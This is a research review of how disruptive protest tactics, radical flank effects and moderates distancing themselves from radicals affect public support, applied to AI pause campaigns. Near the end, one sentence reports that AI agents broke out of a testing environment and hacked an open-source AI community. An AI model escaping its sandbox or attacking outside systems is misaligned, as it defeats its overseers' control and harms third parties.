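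Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, raises a more general objection to experiments of this kind, pointing out that five of the six experiments had no comparison group that read about no protest. Each participant also read one story, whereas outside the laboratory a blockade usually gets far more coverage than a march. Ozden argues that this larger audience could make a blockade's total effect on public support greater, even if each reader is less impressed.

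Wider coverage of disruptive protest helps only if the average reader ends up more favourable than someone who read nothing. If readers end up less favourable, wider coverage does more damage. So the comparison with no protest matters a great deal, and two experiments that include it produced conflicting results.

*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports the largest experiment in this field, a preregistered test with a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, and the researchers compared them with a control group. The extreme actions reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, with larger reductions for more extreme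 actions.

Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* gives preliminary results from the second experiment, which used real news articles in Britain. The researchers collected every mainstream article about disruptive environmental protest over two years and picked 100 at random, favouring those with more readers. Most featured the climate group Just Stop Oil. The researchers then compared 2,573 people who had each read one article with 649 who had read none.

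The share of participants who named the environment as one of Britain's top problems rose by 13%, from 13%. (These must be percentage points, since a rise of 13% of 13% would be too small to detect in a sample of this size.) Support for three environmental policies, including ending sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035, rose by 3%, from 47%. The share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5%, from 54%. Unlike Nylund, these researchers found no change in concern about climate change or in people's intentions to act.

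It isn't clear why French readers turned against climate policy while British readers moved slightly towards it. The British articles often covered harsh legal penalties for protesters, which may have softened readers' reactions. Another possible explanation is that people turn mainly against whatever the protesters are asking for. Vandeweerdt told the University of Copenhagen (2025) that people who saw activists block a road to protest against new Danish motorways became more likely to support the motorways, even though coverage of disruption generally made people rank climate change as more important. But the French participants turned against general climate policies too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

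Peaceful protest does not reliably change minds. In *The effects of turnout at major climate protests on politically-interested bystanders*, Schieferdecker, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) told politically interested Germans how many people had attended large climate demonstrations. Participants came to see the movement as more effective, but their environmental attitudes and voting intentions stayed the same.

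### Support for a separate moderate group

The research above does not test the radical flank effect, which is a change in support for a second group that did not take part in the disruption. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments on this effect, with 2,772 participants in total. The first recruited equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Willer and Feinberg also worked on the 2020 paper.

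In the first experiment, 1,116 people read one of four descriptions of an animal rights group, which varied its demands and tactics independently. The group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to the use of animals for food. It either held peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocked traffic and office doors, threw blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of another group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held demonstrations with singing and speeches.

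The second experiment was preregistered and applied the same design to climate change with 1,656 people. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The second group lobbied governments, sponsored petitions and held peaceful demonstrations.

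The moderate groups did slightly better when the other group had used radical tactics:

| Rating of the moderate group | Other group peaceful | Other group radical |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights: support (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Animal rights: identification (7-point scale) | 4.09 | 4.44 |
| Climate: support (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Climate: identification (100-point scale) | 53.8 | 59.0 |
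| Climate: willingness to act for the group (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

Both increases in support are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers typically vary). If we picked one person at random from each column, the one who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

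The radicals also lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderate group by 0.24. The movement may still benefit overall if the moderates are the ones who meet with legislators, but not if the radical group needs public support to survive.

In the animal rights experiment, radical demands lowered support for the group that made them by 1.93 points, about twice as much as radical tactics did. Unlike radical tactics, they had no significant effect on support for the moderates. In the climate experiment, they had no significant effect on any rating of the moderate group. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public treats actions as better evidence about a group than its stated aims, which the group can word to make itself look good.

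This is some evidence against the idea that a large demand, such as the Sierra Club's on logging or a pause in AI development, makes everyone else look moderate. It does not refute the idea, because participants rated groups, whereas a legislator choosing between a transparency bill and a ban is comparing proposals. But the experimental evidence here does not support the hope that a group can help its allies with the public simply by asking for more.

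The 2020 paper is about support for people who use extreme tactics and for their cause, while the 2022 paper is about support for a separate group that doesn't use them. Their findings are therefore compatible, though their titles may seem to contradict each other. Extreme protest can reduce support for the people who use it and still increase support for a more moderate group. The 2022 experiments also repeated the earlier finding, since radical tactics greatly reduced support for the group that used them.

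The two papers differ in their results on support for the cause itself. It fell in five of the six earlier experiments, but in the later ones radical tactics had no detectable effect on people's willingness to eat less meat or on their support for climate policy. Perhaps reading about a respectable group reminded people that they could support the cause without supporting the radicals. The researchers did not test this, and the questions about the cause differed between the two papers.

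Dasch and colleagues independently tested radical flank effects at about the same time, and also looked at how the radicals themselves were affected. Each participant read an invented newspaper article about two groups. In one version both were peaceful, in another both were violent, and in the third the larger group was peaceful and the smaller one violent. The description of the peaceful group was identical wherever it appeared, so any change in its ratings had to come from whether the other group was peaceful or violent.

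The first study had 485 British participants and was about a university that was cutting sustainable food from its catering. The violent group harassed people who showed no interest in its petition, and a security guard was injured at its demonstration. Support for the peaceful group was 0.50 standard deviations higher when the other group was violent, more than three times the effect in Simpson's experiments. Support for the violent group was not significantly lower when the other group was peaceful than when it was also violent.

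The second study, with 455 Americans, concerned a campaign against fracking in Uintah County, where the violent group rioted and vandalised the mayor's house. Contrast with the violent group raised support for the peaceful group by only 0.16 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance. Support for the violent group fell by 0.54 standard deviations when the article contrasted it with a peaceful one. The main effect of contrast was therefore to hurt the radicals, rather than to help the moderates as in the first study.

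Sympathy for the cause may explain some of the difference between the studies. In the American study, the peaceful group did gain support among the participants most concerned about the environment, though their response did not differ reliably from everyone else's. Nearly all the British participants were concerned about the environment, with only 6.8% scoring at or below the midpoint of the scale. Some of the difference may also be noise, because each version had only about 150 readers.

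Two larger experiments found no benefit to moderates. The French researchers asked about a more moderate climate group and found no evidence that extreme tactics increased support for it. With 8,001 participants, they should have easily detected an effect as large as Simpson's. Joly and colleagues asked about Fridays for Future, the school-strike movement, and found that the Berlin blockade neither helped nor harmed it. Their sample was small enough that they could have missed a slight effect.

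One possible reason is that the radicals in the successful experiments were violent or close to it. They threw stones, injured a guard or called for attacks on farmers. Nearly any other group looks reasonable compared with them, and a sit-in may not provide the same contrast. But the French experiment included damage to infrastructure, which is also much more extreme than a sit-in. There is only weak experimental evidence that nonviolent disruption, the kind AI campaigners mostly use, produces a positive radical flank effect.

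### When moderates reject the radicals

In Simpson's experiments, the moderate group didn't comment on the radicals. Real groups often have to, for example when journalists ask. *They’re going too far* describes a preregistered experiment on the effects of such comments. The participants were 1,407 Austrian adults who were not activists. The sample was representative by age, gender and region, although the researchers had trouble reaching older women.

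The experiment again involved two climate groups. The first used either moderate or radical tactics. The second, a moderate group, either endorsed the first group's actions or distanced itself from them. Radical tactics by the first group increased support for the moderate group only when the moderate group distanced itself from them.

When the moderates rejected the other group's actions, support for them was 0.48 standard deviations higher if that group was radical than if it was peaceful. When they endorsed its actions, the difference was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. Rejecting a radical group made the moderates seem less radical, and people identified with them more. Rejecting a peaceful group brought no such benefit, and people rated the moderates as slightly less warm for it.

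This helps explain why other results vary, but it doesn't cover moderates who say nothing, which is common. The moderates in Simpson's experiment said nothing and gained about 0.14 standard deviations, between the two Austrian figures. Perhaps silence lets some readers notice the contrast and leaves others to assume that the groups agree, but this is only a guess because the experiments took place in different countries.

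The article used in the American study by Dasch and colleagues said that the two groups had once been one and had split over tactics. That sounds like distancing, yet the moderates gained less than in the British study, which mentioned no split. Perhaps mentioning a split also reminds people that the groups have a shared past, as PauseAI and Stop AI do.

On balance, the experiments favour PauseAI's open criticism of disruptive tactics over silence, and clearly favour it over endorsement. By the same logic, marching alongside Pull the Plug is risky, because the public may take a joint event as approval of everything the other group does. The experiments don't measure how distancing affects a movement internally, where it may anger volunteers or end useful cooperation, and the Austrian researchers excluded the people most likely to be angry.

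The table sets out the direction of the main results. A dash means that there is no result to report.

| Experiment | Tactic | Support for the group using it | Support for the cause | Support for a separate moderate group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Blockades, break-in, violent chant | Down | Down in five of six | — |
| Simpson and colleagues | Property damage, threats, stone-throwing | Down | No change | Up slightly |
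| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | Harassment, injury to a guard | Down | — | Up |
| Dasch and colleagues, US | Riot, vandalism | Down | — | No clear change |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Occupation, blockade, damage | Down | Down | No change |
| *They’re going too far* | Radical climate tactics | Down | — | Up only with distancing |
| Nylund and colleagues, Britain | Blockade, spray paint | Down | Concern up | — |
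| Joly and colleagues | Road blockade | Down for its actions | No change | No change |
| Vandeweerdt | Disruptive protests in real news | — | Up slightly | — |

### How much identification explains

Most of these researchers think that tactics change support by changing how much people identify with a group. According to Feinberg and colleagues' last three experiments, readers see an extreme protest as immoral, so they feel less emotional connection to the protesters, identify with them less and support them less. Simpson and colleagues say that moderates seem less radical beside a radical group, so people identify with them more easily and support them more.

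The evidence for these chains is weaker than the evidence that tactics matter. The researchers randomly assigned which protest people read about, but they only measured how much people identified with a group, then checked whether the data fitted the proposed chain. People could just as well identify with a group because they already support it. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier research that followed people over time and found influence in both directions, though identification affected support more strongly than the reverse.

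The two measures may also not be distinct. In the British study by Dasch and colleagues, identification with a group and support for it had a correlation of more than 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Someone who agrees that they feel similar to the protesters and would join their protest may be expressing the same attitude in both answers.

Beliefs about how much other people support a group may matter too. In Simpson's climate experiment, participants who read about radical tactics thought the moderate group had more support from others, and people who thought so tended to support it more themselves. When the researchers controlled for that belief, the remaining effect of radical tactics on support for the moderates was negative. Radical tactics may therefore have hurt the moderates through guilt by association, but less than the contrast with radicals helped them. If opponents worked to strengthen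 the association, the overall effect could become negative.

Vandeweerdt's results suggest that people can support a policy without identifying with the people who campaign for it. But policy support increased less among the readers whose environmentalist identity fell most, so identification still played some part. Vandeweerdt's team asked twelve colleagues whether the effect on policy support or the effect on identity mattered more. Six leaned towards policy support, one leaned towards identity, and five thought it was too uncertain to say. Identity probably matters more to a group that needs recruits than to one that needs a bill to poll well.

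### From experiments to AI campaigns

No one appears to have published an experiment that randomly varies which AI protest tactics participants read about. Researchers have run randomised tests of messages about AI, but these don't show how people react to tactics such as blockades. An experiment on tactics would be fairly easy to run. Each participant could be randomly assigned to read about a blockade at an AI company's office, a march or no protest, and then about a moderate group that endorses, rejects or ignores the protesters. It would need a few thousand participants to detect effects as small as those in Simpson's study.

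Even a good experiment of this kind would make the two groups easier to tell apart than usual. In most of the tests of radical flank effects, participants read a short invented text that named both groups and explained what each had done. Simpson's team also asked comprehension questions. Someone who only sees a headline about protesters at OpenAI may never learn that a moderate group exists. Simpson and colleagues note that their participants read about the second group soon after the first, which probably made them more likely to contrast the two. With a longer gap, participants might have remembered only that activists of this sort throw stones.

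Participants in the experiments also don't hear from the groups' opponents. In a real campaign, an AI company or a hostile politician would have a strong incentive to tell the public that PauseAI and Stop AI are the same people.

Almost all of the experiments measure opinions shortly after a single exposure, while a real campaign may produce months of stories. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, a non-experimental study of 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments, gives some idea of how quickly an effect might fade. When coverage of Last Generation increased, support for Fridays for Future briefly rose in the articles and in comments at left-leaning outlets, and briefly fell in comments at right-leaning ones. Simpson and colleagues, by contrast, had found the same effect among Republicans as among Democrats, so political division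 may matter more in public argument than in a private survey.

Participants in these experiments also mostly report what they would do, and people who say they would attend a protest may never go. Small differences in stated willingness, such as the four points on a 100-point scale in Simpson's climate experiment, could disappear when taking part requires time and effort.

The participants in these experiments are members of the public, not legislators, their staff or executives at AI companies. The experiments therefore cannot test whether disruption pushes a company into a deal with moderates or gives officials a pretext to exclude moderates. Feinberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which extreme protest put effective pressure on institutions, so a tactic that loses public support in all of these experiments could still get a company to negotiate.

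## Studies of real protests on other issues

Real campaigns provide evidence on outcomes that experiments cannot measure, such as donations, votes and changes in policy. But researchers cannot randomly decide which places have protests, so it is harder to tell what a protest caused.

### Just Stop Oil on the M25

Just Stop Oil, a British group founded in 2022, demanded that the government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. In the week of 7 November 2022, its members blocked the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance, so it had the polling company YouGov survey a nationally representative sample just before the blockade and survey the same people again afterwards. Of the 1,741 people in the first survey, 1,415 also answered the second, which closed ten days after the protest ended. Markus Ostarek and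 colleagues later published the results in Nature Sustainability.

Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. This could be a radical flank effect, but COP27, a UN climate summit, opened the day before the blockade and was also in the news. The researchers therefore looked at changes in awareness of Just Stop Oil, and found that support for Friends of the Earth and identification with it had both risen most among the people whose awareness had risen most. The table gives the average scores, and its last column gives the researchers' estimate of how strongly each score rose or fell with awareness.

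| Attitude | Before | After | Link with rising awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for Friends of the Earth | 4.35 | 4.41 | +0.09 |
| Identification with Friends of the Earth | 3.98 | 4.06 | +0.14 |
| Support for climate policies | 4.28 | 4.49 | −0.05 (could be chance) |

These figures suggest a small effect even if the link is causal. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points. If the last column is in the same units as the others, that rise would add about 0.02 points to support for Friends of the Earth, a third of the increase between the two surveys. Something else, perhaps the summit, would have to explain the rest. The blockade therefore shouldn't be credited with the whole 2.6-point rise, which Social Change Lab converts into 1.75 million extra supporters.

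The link between awareness of Just Stop Oil and support for Friends of the Earth may not be causal. Someone who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and climate change, and the climate coverage might have warmed them to Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replies that such a person should also have become more supportive of climate policies, yet rising awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with rising support for those policies. This reply is reasonable, though people can warm to a familiar charity without changing their minds about policy.

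Awareness is also hard to measure. Around 60% of respondents claimed to have heard of an organisation the researchers had made up. Comparing each person's two answers corrects for overclaiming that stays constant, but someone who had become keener to seem well informed about the environment would still appear to have been won over. The surveys also described the two groups to respondents, which probably made the contrast between them clearer than it is in daily life.

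The researchers found signs of polarisation. Knowing more about Just Stop Oil went with stronger support for climate policies among people who already identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, but with weaker support among people who identified only weakly with the group. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared different people, but that comparison cannot separate the effect of the protests from existing differences between well-informed environmentalists and well-informed sceptics. When they looked at how the same people changed over the fortnight, the pattern was weak enough to be due to chance.

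Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil also did not make people more willing to donate to Friends of the Earth, sign its petitions or attend its events. On this evidence, the blockade may have slightly improved a moderate group's reputation without giving it more active supporters or making its policies more popular.

### Other protests that researchers tracked with surveys

Social Change Lab had already studied Just Stop Oil's first large campaign, in which members blockaded oil depots and refineries. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss of public support* reports three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each, in late March and April 2022. Only 18% of respondents supported the protests and 56% opposed them, but support for Just Stop Oil's goals did not fall. The margin of error allows for a drop of at most 0.03 standard deviations, which is tiny.

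The surveys provide weaker evidence that the protests recruited people. The share willing to take part in some form of climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%, but the overall result for willingness was not statistically significant at the usual threshold after the researchers corrected for testing multiple outcomes. Social Change Lab's later report on the M25 mentions the increase without this qualification. Russia had also just invaded Ukraine, and the war's effects on the news and energy prices could have hidden an effect of the protests in either direction. The last survey took place on 19 April, too early to detect a delayed backlash.

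A much bigger protest seems to have had a bigger effect. In April 2019, Extinction Rebellion blocked five road junctions in central London for ten days. Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, followed a nationally representative sample of 832 people, of whom only 442 remained by the final survey. The share who had heard of Extinction Rebellion rose from 9% to 50%, and concern about the environment rose slightly. In separate national polls, the share naming the environment among the country's top three issues rose from roughly 17% to 27%.

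School strikes and a David Attenborough documentary may also have raised concern that spring. Kenward and Brick think, plausibly, that the jump in the polls fits the timing of the blockades better than that of any large school strike. But people who learned about Extinction Rebellion during the protests did not become more concerned than people who didn't. News reports about the protests did not raise concern either in an accompanying experiment with 1,441 people. Kenward took part in the protests, and Extinction Rebellion commissioned the data collection.

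The experiment did show that people's reactions depended on who delivered the message. Extinction Rebellion's own video made viewers more supportive of disruption and more dissatisfied with the government. A BBC clip increased support for disruption by less, and a Daily Mail article had no effect on it. The Daily Mail article did slightly reduce support for a citizens' assembly on the climate, which was one of Extinction Rebellion's main demands and its most distinctive. Average support for an assembly did not rise in the national sample, although ten days of blockades made the group famous. This is discouraging for Pull the Plug, which makes a similar demand about AI.

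Disruption can also cause a clear backlash, at least for a while. In April 2023, members of the group Animal Rising went onto the racetrack at the Grand National, Britain's biggest horse race, and delayed the start. Rogers, Özden and colleagues describe the overall results as mixed. Donations and sign-ups to the group increased, but people who knew about the protest became more accepting of using animals for entertainment and agreed less that society's relationship with animals is broken.

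Faunalytics' *The Long-Term Impact Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest* describes a six-month follow-up in a study of 1,356 people. By then, the link between knowing about the protest and having less favourable views had largely disappeared. The simplest explanation is that people got over their annoyance. They may also have forgotten what they knew about the protest, which would weaken any link by making those who had noticed it harder to distinguish from those who hadn't.

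Even if this backlash did fade, a group that protests every month might provoke a new one before the last has passed. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* raises this possibility and adds that nobody yet knows how long such effects last. The gains from protest may fade too, and it would be inconsistent to assume that only the harm does. The M25 surveys ended too soon to show whether Friends of the Earth kept its new supporters.

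### Donations to civil rights groups

Donations are in one way better evidence than surveys, because donors give up money. Haines collected figures on the outside income of seven American civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970, including gifts from individuals, churches, trade unions, foundations and companies. He ranked the groups from the National Urban League, the most moderate, through the NAACP and Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference to the Congress of Racial Equality and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, the most radical.

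The moderate groups' income generally rose from 1957, and the whole movement's income grew dramatically in the 1960s. The two most radical groups' income fell after 1965. Haines concluded that white donors had responded to the radicals by funding moderate groups as an alternative. This contradicted the common belief that radicals had provoked a white backlash that hurt the whole movement.

The data are poor, however. Morgan (1990) notes in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* that 46% of the income figures are either estimates or missing. An estimate that puts money in the wrong year could create a false jump in donations after a radical action, or hide a real one. Haines also argued that the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers made moderates more acceptable, but neither group is among the seven. Morgan suspects that Haines could not find reliable figures for them.

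Even complete figures would leave other explanations open. Donors might have given because they saw police attacking peaceful marchers on television, and might have picked the NAACP because they knew its name. Some of the moderates' later gains may also have been money that donors moved from the radicals. That would still be a positive radical flank effect for the moderates, but the movement as a whole would have gained less than the moderates did. Monthly figures could help show whether moderates' income rose after radical actions and not after other events that put civil rights in the news.

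### Votes and headlines in the 1960s

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that counties near nonviolent protests became 1.6–2.5% more Democratic in presidential elections. In 1968, however, violent protests probably moved 1.5–7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, which Wasow thinks was enough to decide the election for Richard Nixon.

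Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of violence on voting. Comparing places with and without riots would be misleading because they already differed in many ways that affect voting. But rain keeps people off the streets whatever their politics. Riots broke out in many cities after King's assassination in April 1968, and there was less rioting where it rained. If the rainy places voted more Democratic in November than similar dry places, less rioting is a likely reason, because a week of rain in April should hardly affect a November election in any other way.

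This is much better evidence of cause than a before-and-after survey, but it still rests on assumptions. Rain may also have kept people away from peaceful vigils, in which case the estimate includes the vigils' effect too. And weather covers whole regions, so the places where it rained may have happened to share political trends. The estimate's range, from 1.5% to 7.9%, is too wide to rely on any particular figure.

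Wasow's result for nonviolent protest comes from following the same counties over time rather than from differences in rainfall. This makes it harder to rule out that organisers chose places where opinion was already moving their way. The evidence that riots lost votes is therefore stronger than the evidence that peaceful protest won them.

Wasow argues that tactics mattered because they affected how the news media described the issue. In *What the 1960s civil rights protests can teach us about fighting racism*, he told Science News that a nonviolent protest covered in the news predicted a front-page headline about civil rights the next day, while a violent one predicted a headline with a word like "riot". Public concern followed a similar path. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, then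 fell almost as fast. By August 1967, 41% named problems related to crime and disorder.

Civil rights organisers often held Southern protests in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news, and they chose Selma, Alabama, partly because it was close to television stations in Montgomery. Nonviolent protests had the most effect when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. This may not hold for small blockades today, since Joly and colleagues found no extra sympathy for Berlin activists whom a driver had attacked.

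Other research on riots is more mixed. Wasow cites a study by Ryan Enos and colleagues in which violent protest in Los Angeles mobilised some voters and shifted the results of education ballot measures in a liberal direction. Other studies have found that unrest led to more welfare spending or encouraged businesses to adopt affirmative action. Enos told Stanford Social Innovation Review that the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones and happened near the peak of racial tension, which makes the two hard to compare.

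Wasow found a damaging backlash, while Haines, who studied many of the same years, found that moderate groups received more money. Both findings could be right, because white donors to civil rights groups were a small and sympathetic part of the public. They could have responded to unrest by giving more to the NAACP while millions of other white voters chose Nixon. A movement that depends on a few donors could easily mistake their reaction for the public's.

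Wasow classes riots and similar events as violence, and counts civil disobedience as nonviolent protest even when it broke the law. Sit-ins at AI companies therefore count as nonviolent, though they are far smaller than the protests Wasow studied.

### Violent flanks

Violent campaigns have also done worse in research that compares countries. Wasow cites work by Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth in which nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 53% of the time and violent ones about 26%. But testing for a radical flank effect requires a different comparison, between nonviolent campaigns that had an armed group alongside them and those that did not.

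Chenoweth and Schock made that comparison for 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all with far-reaching aims such as overthrowing a government. Campaigns with an armed group alongside them were no more likely to succeed. They also attracted fewer participants, and campaigns with fewer participants succeeded less often, so armed groups may have done indirect harm. The main rival explanation is that government repression caused both the armed groups and the low turnout, by giving people a reason to take up arms and making them afraid to march. These campaigns also differ greatly from a dispute over AI regulation in a democracy.

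A review of flank research by Chamberlain and Madsen also found that violence makes a negative effect more likely. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, which summarises the review, the backlash often spreads to moderates. The reverse happened in the British experiment by Dasch and colleagues, perhaps because participants read a clear account of what each group had done.

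Hendrik Meyer, who studies media coverage of protest, suggests that nonviolent tactics can sometimes cross the same moral line as violence. He thinks Last Generation had rather negative effects, possibly because Germans are so attached to their cars that a road blockade offends them as violence might elsewhere. German newspapers also covered the group mainly in terms of extremism and crime, so it is hard to know how much people were reacting to the blockades and how much to the reporting.

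Fear may change what companies do, even if the tactics that cause it repel the public. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty campaigned against Huntingdon Life Sciences, which tested products on animals, by pressuring the firms that did business with it. Faunalytics' *The Challenges Of Researching Animal Advocacy Protests* describes interviews in which moderate organisers said that many firms cut their ties because they feared retaliation from the radicals. Activists are not the best source on a company's motives, and the firms might have left to avoid bad publicity, but the organisers' explanation is believable.

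### From press coverage to policy in Britain

Just Stop Oil announced in March 2025 that it would end its disruptive protests, saying it had won. By then a Labour government had banned new licences for oil and gas extraction in the North Sea, which was the group's main demand. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) looked at three years of press coverage and polls to see how much credit or blame the group deserved. Two of the three researchers had belonged to other climate groups that use civil disobedience, though not to Just Stop Oil.

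Just Stop Oil was extremely good at getting attention. Extinction Rebellion's march in London in April 2023 was at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest, but Just Stop Oil received more coverage that month. After it disrupted Wimbledon and other events in July 2023, 427 articles in the sports pages mentioned climate change, compared with a monthly average of 157.

Much of the coverage of Just Stop Oil was hostile, and it became less informative over time. The Daily Mail used the word "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles on the group. The Guardian was more sympathetic, but the share of its articles that clearly stated what the group wanted fell from 19 of 27 in April 2022 to 2 of 34 in June 2023. When the researchers surveyed 250 people that summer, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Many campaigners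 for an AI pause also have a specific demand that is easily confused with a cruder one, such as getting rid of AI altogether.

Hostile coverage may harm a cause less than it harms the people campaigning for it. In the Cabot Institute's *Just Stop Oil* (2022), Colin Davis describes a three-year study he worked on, which included experiments in Britain, the United States and Poland that varied how news reports presented nonviolent protests. Negative reports reduced support for the protesters but not for their demands. This fits Just Stop Oil's record. Only 16% of the public viewed the group favourably in 2023, but concern about climate change stayed high throughout its campaign.

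Coverage of oil and gas licences rose from 106 articles in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, shortly after a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. Berglund and colleagues think the group contributed to the increase. But the Conservative government was defending new licences that summer, and ministers attacked Labour as the "political wing" of Just Stop Oil. So some articles mentioned both subjects because politicians had linked them, and the government's decision would have made news without any protest.

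In May 2023 more people supported than opposed a ban on new licences. By July more opposed it, but by February 2025 supporters were ahead again. Conservative voters shifted the most, which suggests that they were following their party's leaders. Berglund and colleagues conclude that Just Stop Oil had no discernible effect on opinion about licences, and that nobody can say whether the parties would have taken different positions without the group. Its claim of victory therefore rests mostly on having asked for a policy that a new government then adopted.

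The harm to protest rights is easier to trace. The Conservative government cited Just Stop Oil to justify tougher laws, which also apply to moderate groups. Police used those laws mainly against Just Stop Oil. Courts sentenced five of its members to between four and five years in prison. Public support for such laws was already high before the group existed, but the group seems to have weakened people's objections to severe sentences. In a 2023 survey, only 29% wanted prison sentences for nonviolent road-blocking in general, whereas most people in a 2024 survey approved of the sentences Just Stop Oil's members had received.

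Insulate Britain, which blocked motorways the year before Just Stop Oil appeared, has a similar record. It wanted the government to insulate all social housing by 2025 and every home by 2030, according to Bright Blue, a think tank that opposed its tactics. Davis found that mentions of "insulation" in British newspapers doubled in the months after the protests began on 13 September 2021. He excluded the word "Insulate", so the group's name does not explain the increase.

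The policy came later, in November 2022, when the government promised £6 billion for insulating homes, according to The Eco Experts, a consumer website. By then Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed energy bills even higher. The protests may have helped make insulation a familiar answer to high bills, but given the timing, energy prices were more likely the main cause.

The newspaper data could help distinguish between the two explanations. Rising gas prices should have increased coverage of heat pumps, draught-proofing and other ways to save energy too. If mentions of insulation rose much more than mentions of these, the protests probably caused the difference, though that wouldn't show that they also led to the money.

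### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops came closer than any of these to winning a pause on a technology, which is why people interested in AI protest have studied it. Like AI, genetic modification was new and potentially very profitable, and powerful companies were selling it. Critics also had no obvious disaster to point to, such as a nuclear meltdown.

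In the mid-1980s most Europeans had barely heard of GM technology. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to it rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several countries banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. Campaigners also pressured shops, and all the major supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products between March 1998 and the spring of 1999. In June 1999, five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which halted approvals across the EU for about three years.

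The campaign's effects outlasted the halt. In 2018, European farmers grew less than 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, while American farmers grew more than 70 million. The campaign does not appear to have needed large crowds. Small groups got plenty of media coverage by occupying the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto in superhero costumes, or by protesting naked at the World Food Summit.

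But protest was only one of several things that changed in those years. In March 1996, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating beef from cattle with mad cow disease. The first GM crops reached Europe at about the same time, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Mad cow disease and cloning made people more nervous about what scientists and regulators were doing to farm animals and food, though neither had much to do with GM food. Campaigners were ready to use this unease, and it is hard to say how far they would have got without it.

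They also had allies in Green parties, which were in government in several countries, and farmers, consumer groups and religious organisations joined the campaign. The campaign therefore combined outside pressure with insider advocacy, and nobody has worked out how much each contributed. It is also not a clear example of a radical flank effect, because nobody has measured whether the naked protesters made ministers more willing to listen to consumer groups.

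Economic conditions favoured the campaign against GM food more than they favour campaigns to regulate or pause AI. GM food offered shoppers little beyond slightly lower prices, so a supermarket could drop it and lose almost nothing. Many people use AI every day and would notice if it stopped improving, although a pause would let them keep the systems they already have. Frontier AI companies also depend heavily on investors who care about profits years from now, so a consumer boycott would put less pressure on them than it did on supermarkets.

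EU rules also helped the campaign, because a few determined governments could hold up approvals for the whole EU. Campaigners for an international pause on AI would instead have to persuade the governments of nearly all countries with enough computing power, including the United States and China, because companies could continue their work in any that refused to join.

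## Public opinion on AI and whether the climate findings carry over

When researchers studied disruptive climate protests, climate change was already a familiar issue with well-known campaign groups. AI is a newer issue, and its campaign groups are much smaller. Large majorities want AI development to be slower or more tightly controlled, but surveys have usually found that people care more about other problems.

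### How many people want AI to slow down

The latest American polls followed alarming news about AI. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI community. In September, current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development.

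The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled Americans late that month. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Among Democrats, 76% chose "too fast", as did 54% of Republicans, according to Pointer's *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (2026).

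*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, found that 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Someone can worry about extinction while thinking it unlikely, so these answers don't show how likely respondents think it is. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The poll also found that 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

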